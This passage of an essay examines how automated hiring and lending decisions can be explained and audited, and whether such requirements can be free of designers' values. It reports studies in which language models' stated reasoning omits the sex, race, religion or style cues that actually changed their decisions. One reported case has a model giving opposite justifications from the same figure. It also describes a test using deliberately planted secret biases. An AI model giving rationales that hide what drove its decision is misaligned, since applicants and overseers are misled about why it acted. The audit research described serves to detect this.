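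Testing every stated reason this way takes many runs, and a tester can vary only the factors she thinks of. A letter could pass the test for every reason it states and still omit the influence of April's race. Baum and colleagues' standard therefore requires a second kind of test, which looks for influences the model left out.

### Making a program apply the rules

An employer can avoid much of this testing by not having the language model make the decision. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into computer code and an ordinary program runs the code to get the answer. The code then accurately shows how the program got from the inputs to the answer.

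In hiring, the employer could write the rule itself: interview anyone with at least 12 months' experience of leading a team and either a relevant degree or three years as a programmer. The language model would only extract the facts from each CV and quote the passage it relied on. Peter might then read:

> Our program rejected your application because we require 12 months of experience leading a team and it counted ten. It relied on this line of your CV: "Led a team of four, March 2023 to January 2024."

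This explanation meets Baum and colleagues' conditions, since the rule determines what each fact contributes. Peter can also use the explanation. If he led another team at an earlier job, he knows what to send.

The language model could still misread the CV. It might count "coordinated four programmers" as leading a team for Petra but not for Peter. But this bias is easier to detect than bias in an overall judgement. An inspector can change the name and compare the extracted facts, which should be identical. Peter can also check the facts against his own CV.

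The method can't handle open-ended judgement. Young notes that it doesn't work for questions nobody can translate into code, and "communicates well" is hard to express as a rule. An employer that uses only countable criteria may reject good applicants with unusual careers. The employer would also miss patterns like the one in Baum and colleagues' example, where people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs, unless someone wrote the pattern down as a rule. That person would then have to defend the rule, which might be an advantage.

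A cheaper alternative is to put the rules in the prompt and have the language model apply them itself, showing its steps. This can work if the rules allow only one answer, because an inspector can then check whether the answer follows from the rules and the facts without knowing what happened inside the model. But if the rules require "relevant experience" or "strong potential", the model can often write a valid-looking argument for either result. The model also may not follow a rule just because it is in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that models discriminated even though every prompt included an instruction not to.

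### What a regulator could ask for today

Regulators can already audit models that don't report their reasons faithfully. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) describes an automated audit that needs no access to a model's internals. One language model reads a sample of applications and suggests factors that might influence decisions. The audit then generates two versions of each application that differ in one factor, has the model under test decide on both, and checks whether that model's reasoning cites the factor.

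The audit counts only the pairs in which the decision changed. If b applications succeed only in the first version and c only in the second, the usual test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose an auditor tests 2,000 CVs under both a woman's name and a man's, and the model invites 110 people only under the woman's name and 60 only under the man's. The gap is 50 in 2,000, or 2.5 percentage points, and χ² = 50²/170 = 14.7. For a single factor, anything above 3.84 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. An auditor who tests 40 factors should use a threshold of about 10.4, because some factors would otherwise seem to matter by chance. The result exceeds both thresholds. The auditor then reports the factor as unmentioned if it appears in the model's reasoning for no more than 30 per cent of the changed decisions.

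Arcuschin and colleagues tried this on seven models, using real CVs and artificial loan and university applications. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points, and their stated reasons usually did not mention these preferences. The audit also found factors that a check limited to race and sex would miss. For example, two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the application was in formal language.

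In one pair of loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model justified both results with the same debt-to-income ratio, calling it too high in one version and acceptable in the other. A lender that sent out the explanation that the ratio was too high would be citing a real number from the file, even though the sentence about religion had changed the decision.

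To test their audit, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour certain applicants, and the audit found 85 per cent of the planted biases. The audit can miss factors that nobody suggests, and rewriting an application may change more than the intended factor. It also doesn't determine whether an influence is wrongful, since an employer might have a good reason to value clear writing.

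A regulator could build on this work with five requirements for companies that use language models to decide about people:

1. **Test the decisions in real conditions.** The audit should use the company's actual prompt, including its culture statement and selection targets, since Karvonen and Marks found that bias can appear only when these are present.
2. **Report the effect as well as the silence.** Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity, so the audit left many factors off its list of unmentioned influences. A model that openly favours one group still favours it.
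3. **Test the stated reasons.** For a sample of letters, the company should change each stated reason and check that the decision responds.
4. **Keep the reasoning and don't train on its acceptability.** The company should store the prompt, the model version and the full reasoning where it has access to them. Its supplier should disclose whether training rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning.
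5. **Use code for fixed criteria.** If the employer requires 12 months' experience, a program should do the comparison and the letter should quote the evidence.

An audit of thousands of applications can't establish why the model rejected Peter. If he complained, an authority could rerun his stored application under several men's and women's names. A language model may decide differently each time, so the authority would need many runs. If the model invited him in 12 of 100 runs under men's names and 31 of 100 under women's, Peter would have good evidence that his sex had counted against him, even if the letter mentioned only his experience.

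## Can the requirement be stated independently of the designer's values?

The engineer at Ana's bank made thirteen choices to turn one legal phrase into a software requirement. An auditor who tests the language model that rejected Peter must also choose which factors to vary and how large a gap to tolerate. If another engineer or auditor would choose differently, the requirement may reflect personal values as much as the law.

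People who call a requirement neutral may mean that it can be free of the designer's own values, because a law, a regulator or the people affected have made the choices for her. They may also mean that it can be free of all values, which is a much stronger claim. If a statute requires banks to send refusal letters within 24 hours, the designer no longer decides how long applicants wait. But the deadline still reflects the values of the legislators, who had to weigh applicants' interest in a quick answer against the cost to banks.

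A choice counts as a value judgement here if a reasonable person could have chosen differently and the difference affects something people care about. The designer's motives don't matter. For example, an engineer who copies a deadline from an old project without thinking about it has still decided how long applicants wait.

### Publishing everything

A designer who tries to publish everything still has to choose what to include. Ana's bank could release its code, formula and cut-off, but it would still have to decide whether "everything" includes the formulas it rejected, the emails in which managers discussed the cut-off, and the records of past borrowers, who have a claim to privacy.

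Someone also has to make the disclosed material usable. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that experts select, translate and simplify it, and that many of them work for the companies that built the systems. Disclosure therefore shifts the choice of what to present from the designer to the experts who interpret the material.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came close to full disclosure. Its child welfare office uses a program that scores the risk of maltreatment for each child reported to the office, and staff consider the score when they decide whether to investigate. The county published much of its data and its methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher observe the staff at work. Yet researchers still disagree about the program. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias. Others found racial disparities in its predictions and said staff had reduced their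 effect because they distrusted the scores. Another critic argued that the program discriminates against the poor.

Better data might settle part of that dispute, but not the question of what should count as bias. Pamuk objects that county officials never publicly defended their own answer to that question.

### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

In 2017 the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way to check a system without publishing it. They wanted organisations to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they fixed a rule in advance and applied the same rule to every case. Ana's bank could do this in three steps:

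1. Before it looks at any applications, the bank combines its formula with a long random number, runs both through a public function and publishes the short string of characters that comes out. Nobody can work back from the string to the formula, and the bank can't find a different formula that produces the same string. Cryptographers call this a commitment, and it works like a sealed envelope.
2. The bank calculates Ana's result from her data.
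3. It sends her a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the formula in the envelope gives this result for her data but reveals nothing else about the formula.

In symbols, the bank publishes c = H(f, r), where f is the formula, r the random number and H the public function. For Ana's data x and her result y, the bank then proves that it knows an f and an r for which H(f, r) = c and f(x) = y. Every applicant's proof refers to the same c, so the bank can't use different formulas for different applicants.

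It is possible to prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. In a standard illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which is red. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Cryptographers have extended the idea to calculations.

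This candidate comes closest to neutrality, since two inspectors with opposite politics would reach the same conclusion from the same proof. But the proof does not show whether the rule is a good one. A bank that refused everyone from one district would pass if it had committed to that rule in advance.

Consistency is itself a value, and it can conflict with others. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, describes a 96-year-old man charged with speeding in Rhode Island in 2019. He told the court he had been driving his disabled son, who has cancer, to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man" and dismissed the case. If the court had been required to prove that it applied one announced rule to every driver, it could have dismissed the case only if the rule already contained such an exception. Anyone who requires procedural regularity has decided that preventing favouritism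 is worth some loss of mercy.

### Setting a pass mark for faithfulness

A regulator could instead require explanations to match the model in at least 95 per cent of cases. Someone then has to decide how to count the cases. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 of a bank's letters:

| Applicants | Letters tested | Letters that match the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term residents | 900 | 882 | 98% |
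| Recent immigrants | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The bank passes if the regulator applies the 95 per cent threshold to the total and fails if the regulator applies it to each group. Both calculations are correct. Requiring every group to pass protects small groups but costs the bank more, and a regulator can't choose between the two without deciding how much that protection is worth.

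A percentage also counts all errors equally. If a letter wrongly cites Ana's income as a reason, she may waste months trying to earn more. If it leaves out the missed payment, she never learns about the mix-up. Pamuk argues more generally that whether a simplified copy of a model is good enough depends on what the recipient wants to do with it.

Two perfectly faithful letters can name different reasons, because the baseline determines which factor comes first and the measure of distance determines which counterfactual is nearest. A regulator could therefore eliminate the pass mark by demanding a perfect match and still not settle which reasons a letter gives.

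### Fixing a list of contents

The French decree largely meets the modest claim because it leaves an authority little choice about what to disclose. The list of required disclosures reflects the values of the government that wrote it. It includes weights but not the reasons for choosing them, which helps people who want to check a calculation more than people who think the rule is unfair.

A list rarely specifies how much detail to give. "One missed payment, from the credit bureau" and "a payment of $35 to a phone company, missed on 3 March, from the credit bureau" both give the data and their source, but only the longer entry would let Ana see at once that the debt isn't hers. Numbered levels like those of the IEEE don't solve this, since someone still has to decide which level a system needs.

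Some items also influence how people behave. Pamuk argues that a counterfactual explanation helps a person get what she wants but gives the decision-maker power over her, because she has to follow advice she can't check. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of students it identified. If it told one student which phrases led it to revoke her visa, the explanation would be accurate and useful, but it would also discourage others from speaking freely, because they would avoid those phrases. Legislators who put counterfactuals on a list have to decide whether that influence is acceptable for the decisions the list covers.

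### Testing what readers can do

The engineer at Ana's bank planned to give 50 people a letter with a false entry and require at least 40 of them to find it. Such a test relies on evidence of what readers can do with the letter instead of the designer's opinion of it. But the choice of task can determine which letter does better. Suppose 44 readers find the false entry in a letter listing the data on file, but only 22 can work out how to get approved. With a letter listing counterfactuals, 31 find the entry and 45 know how to get approved. The bank would send the first letter if the regulator cared most about correcting errors, and the second if it cared most about future applications.

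Experiments support choosing the task first. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews studies of people who work with AI recommendations. Feature attributions and counterfactuals generally did little to help them predict the system's behavior or make better decisions. People relied less on wrong answers and performed better in a few studies where researchers designed explanations to make the answers to a particular task easier to check.

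The pass mark raises the same problem as the faithfulness test. The letter passes if 40 out of 50 readers find the false entry, even if the ten who miss it are the only ten who read the language poorly.

### Kasirzadeh's case that values can't be removed

All of these tests take the model as given. Kasirzadeh argues that value judgements enter much earlier, when people build the model, and that an explanation has to expose them. Kasirzadeh's example is Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Six kinds of explanation could help answer why:

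| Kind of explanation | What Nora could learn | Value judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Which features the system used to describe her | What matters about a candidate, and whether anyone can measure it |
| Training data | Whose records the system learned from | Whom to include, and which errors to tolerate |
| Mathematical | What the system was built to optimise | Whether this kind of calculation should decide who gets a job |
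| Correlational | Which of her features tend to go with rejection | Which statistical assumptions are acceptable |
| Causal | Which features led to her rejection | Whether one can sensibly imagine changing someone's ethnicity and nothing else |
| Example-based | Who got the job with a similar CV | Which people are similar enough to compare |

Most explanation methods cover only the last three kinds. They start from the features somebody has already chosen, so they can't show what that choice left out. If Nora has overcome great hardship and the system records only her age, sex, education and time in her last job, no ranking of those four features will include that hardship.

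Designers of an American system for allocating extra health care used patients' predicted costs to measure how much they would benefit. This put Black patients at a disadvantage, because less money tends to be spent on them than on other patients who are equally ill. A faithful explanation could have told a patient that her predicted costs were low without revealing that the designers had chosen to treat cost as a measure of need.

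Even a sensible rule for choosing comparisons leaves room for judgement. Philosophers have suggested comparing a person with the narrowest group for which adequate statistics exist. But someone has to decide which statistics are adequate. A wider group gives more reliable figures, though its members are less like Nora.

This is a strong argument against the bold claim, because nobody can explain a result without first settling what to measure and whom to compare. One weaker step is Kasirzadeh's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does best on every possible problem. A bank doesn't face every possible problem, and it can test two methods on its own records. Deciding which errors matter most takes a value judgement, but once the bank has decided, it can use its records to check which method makes fewer of them.

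Kasirzadeh also holds that "because she is female" would not be a good explanation of Nora's rejection even if it were true, since law and ethics rule out sex as a factor. But Lazar points out that people may most need an explanation after an unjustified decision. Whether Nora's sex lowered her score is a question of fact, even though judging the decision wrong depends on values.

The argument also does not defeat the modest claim. Kasirzadeh wants affected people, ethicists and social scientists to help judge explanations, which would give designers' own values less influence.

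### Disclosing the values instead

If an organisation can't remove its values, it could publish them. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò developed a framework of this kind, which Buijsman discusses, and call it "design publicity". The organisation tells the public:

- what goals the system pursues, and within what limits
- how the designers turned those goals into something a computer can measure
- how well the system achieves them in tests
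- how people can verify that it applies the same rules to everyone, for which a proof like Kroll's would serve

Turning a goal into a measurement is where a bank's values are easiest to miss. Suppose a bank earns G when a borrower repays and loses L when she defaults. If p is the probability that she defaults, lending is profitable when (1 − p)G > pL, which means

p < G / (G + L)

With G = $1,000 and L = $9,000, the bank lends to people whose risk of default is below 10 per cent. If it also counted a benefit of $500 to each borrower who repays, the limit would rise to 1,500/10,500, or 14.3 per cent. An applicant with a 12 per cent risk would get the loan under the second calculation but not the first. She would learn from design publicity, but not from principal reasons or a counterfactual, that the bank had given her interests no weight, and she could then object.

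The bank would have to state its choice and its reasons so that people could criticise the choice and press for a change, but it wouldn't have to persuade everyone that the choice was right.

Philosophers of science have debated a similar proposal, that researchers should disclose the values behind their work, and they see a difficulty that also applies to software. A non-expert mostly wants to know how a system will affect the things she cares about. The designers' goals are only indirect evidence of that, because a system can have effects nobody intended. For example, a program for classifying skin lesions learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because doctors had photographed malignant lesions beside a ruler more often than benign ones. Even an honest statement of the designers' values would not have warned patients about this. People may also misunderstand such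 a statement if the designers use "fair" to mean equal error rates and the public takes it to mean something else.

This objection is convincing against a statement of goals alone. It is weaker against the full proposal, which includes test results, but those results help only if somebody tested for the right problem. An organisation should therefore also report what happens to different groups once the system is in use.

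Some evidence suggests that non-experts can use such information. When the pandemic stopped British school-leaving exams in 2020, the government used an algorithm to award grades from schools' past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep grades in line with earlier years. Pamuk says this explanation let the public trace the unequal results to particular choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

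It is hard to tell how much the explanation contributed, because students could see the damage in their own grades and all received them at the same time. A bank, by contrast, refuses applicants one at a time.

Design publicity also does little to help a person whose case went wrong. As Buijsman points out, it lets people challenge the system as a whole but not the reasoning behind a particular decision. Ana could read every value her bank has declared and still not learn about the stranger's debt.

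### Why would anyone owe her reasons?

Whether Ana should get the bank's values, her own data or nothing depends on what the reasons are for. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation based on "informed self-advocacy". In Buijsman's summary, people need to understand the rules they live under to pursue their goals, and to understand past decisions to get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. This right would entitle Ana to know the bank's criteria before she applies and its reasons after it refuses her.

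The argument works well for credit, jobs and benefits, where people can act on what they learn. It doesn't settle what a short letter should contain if the most useful advice for next time differs from the best evidence for an appeal.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations could promote fairness and autonomy but doubts that they add up to a right. To establish a right, one must show that the benefit justifies the burden on whoever has to provide it. Taylor argues that the explanations people need are often deeper than a list of factors. If a bank refuses a mortgage because of a short loan history, the applicant may want to know why it counts loan history at all. It might indicate responsible borrowing, or it might just be a sign of wealth. Taylor raises three problems:

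- An opaque system may not reveal even which factors made a difference.
- Software has no reasons of its own, so asking it for them may make no sense.
- Companies would have to open their decisions to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced.

Taylor therefore recommends judging systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing why it does so.

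Outcomes are better evidence of discrimination than a letter explaining a single decision, which can rarely reveal it. The argument against requiring reasons is less convincing. A bank has reasons for counting loan history, even if its software doesn't. Taylor replies that companies usually keep their reasons secret, but a legal duty to give reasons exists partly to end that secrecy. American lenders have named their principal reasons for denying credit for half a century, so companies can meet at least that limited duty.

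Auditing outcomes also does little for the individual, since an audit can't establish why a system rejected one person. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve fairness and autonomy. Focusing on outcomes wouldn't be more neutral, because someone would have to choose which outcomes to measure.

### Robbins's catch

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that a decision needs an explanation only if it is harmful, whether a person or an AI makes it. A father, for example, expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing.

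One of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks it can't do harm, because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than before. But as Robbins partly admits in a footnote, operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest when the program doesn't flag one. Robbins is still right that the duty to explain should depend on a decision's consequences, and the GDPR makes it depend on how seriously the decision affects someone.

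Robbins's second argument is a catch-22. To judge whether an explanation is acceptable, a person must already know which considerations are acceptable. In that case, programmers could write those considerations into ordinary software, and nobody would need machine learning.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) answer that people can agree on which considerations should count without knowing how much weight each should get. A law school might decide to admit students on their college grades and admission test scores alone, and use machine learning to find the best combination. Another answer is that people often recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. In Robbins's own example, a loan algorithm counts an applicant's short height against him. A loan officer would reject that reason even if she had never thought of banning it.

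Robbins's view also changes who should receive the explanation. Robbins thinks the explanation should let the person using the system accept or overrule the result, so it should go to the loan officer, who knows whether a given debt ratio is too high. Robbins allows that applicants may sometimes need explanations for other purposes. But an engineer who aimed only to help the loan officer accept or overrule results could satisfy the requirement without sending Ana anything.

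### Buijsman's reply to the case for accuracy

Several philosophers hold that an opaque system is acceptable if it is accurate enough. Buijsman replies that the final decision is what matters, that a person often makes it with the system's help, and that a more accurate system may not improve it.

In one experiment, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Others also saw the answers of an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time, but they scored 53.9 per cent because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. They did worse with a system that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort when the system was better.

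These results show that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee good outcomes. They don't show that explanations would help, and Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanation methods have mostly failed to help. The reply is stronger on correcting errors later, since people can't dispute faulty reasoning they never see, and designers can't easily repair it. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still produced better decisions, there would be no objection to it on grounds of outcomes. The case for explanation would then rest on autonomy and on people's right to speak up for themselves.

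Like Robbins, Buijsman concludes that the decision is what needs explaining. An official may use an opaque system as long as she can explain her decision without referring to the system's output. This would allow a program that points out missing documents, but not one that produces a score for her to approve.

### Demanding justifiability

Babic and colleagues would require organisations to justify their decisions instead of explaining opaque models. They argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to identify motivating reasons, the ones that led the system to its decision, but can't. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply even for an opaque model.

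They imagine Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed 57th in a queue of 100 people for a kidney. A list of how much each feature contributed to his ranking wouldn't tell him whether it was fair. The hospital should defend the ranking by pointing to how urgently patients need a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed and how long they would live with it, and by showing that race played no part. Such a defense would be very hard to make if the first 50 places all went to older white patients in poor health and the last 50 to younger Black patients in good health.

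Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal court, which examines whether a judge's stated reasons are sound, not what secretly motivated the judge. The comparison suits disputes about rules better than disputes about facts. American appeal courts usually accept the trial court's findings of fact, but Ana needs to challenge the facts.

One of their examples also shows why justification isn't enough. They describe a transparent algorithm that allocates organs fairly except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars, and they note that understanding it would rightly reduce people's trust. But people could discover the penalty only by seeing how the algorithm worked. If it were opaque, the hospital could justify the queue by medical need and never mention the cars, which is also a risk under Górski's proposal.

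A justifiability requirement is also the least neutral, since applying it means judging whether a decision is right. Babic and colleagues leave open which ethical standard should apply, and whether to judge the process, the results or both. They expect the answer to vary between fields. For instance, a lottery might be a fair way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, but not to allocate organs in normal times.

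### Can checking be neutral once the purpose is public?

A defender of neutral requirements could accept all this and reply that society should settle the purpose openly, after which inspectors only have to check the facts. The purpose does fix a good deal:

| Public purpose | Who gets the account | What it contains | What an inspector could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | The applicant | The data on file and their sources | Whether readers can find a false entry |
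| Succeeding next time | The applicant | Changes that would lead to approval | Whether the model approves after those changes |
| Keeping staff in control | The employee who decides | The factors behind the score | Whether staff notice wrong scores |
| Exposing discrimination | A regulator | Results and errors for each group | Whether the figures match the records |
| Judging the system | The public | Its goals, cut-offs and effects | Whether the bank uses the cut-off it declared |

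Once a legislature has chosen a purpose for the requirement and a regulator has set the sample, the task and the pass mark, inspectors can check compliance without sharing the same values. Those who disagree about whether banks should count length of credit history can still agree that 43 of 50 readers found the false entry. They need access to the model and the records, and someone other than the bank has to pick the cases. The check is then largely independent of the engineer's values, but the requirement still reflects those of the legislature that chose the purpose and the regulator that set the pass mark.

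If the law uses a phrase such as "meaningful information" without defining it, inspectors have to decide for themselves what it requires. Two of them could then disagree about the same letter without either having made a mistake.

A neutral check also can't show that the norms are good enough. Pamuk distinguishes accountability to rules fixed in advance from accountability to people who may judge by their own standards. By Pamuk's account, the British grading algorithm was properly authorised, followed its rules and didn't discriminate on any legally protected ground. An inspector would have passed it, but the public rejected it because it favoured private schools, which no rule had forbidden. Pamuk concludes that checking against existing law is enough for systems that merely apply that law, but not for those that create new winners and losers.

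The engineer can't leave every choice to others either. Her requirement didn't cover what to tell an applicant who couldn't reach the minimum score even by paying off every credit card, and no statute is likely to cover that case. She has to decide before the letter goes out, but she can record what she chose and why, so that the regulator or an applicant who got the letter can ask the bank to change it.
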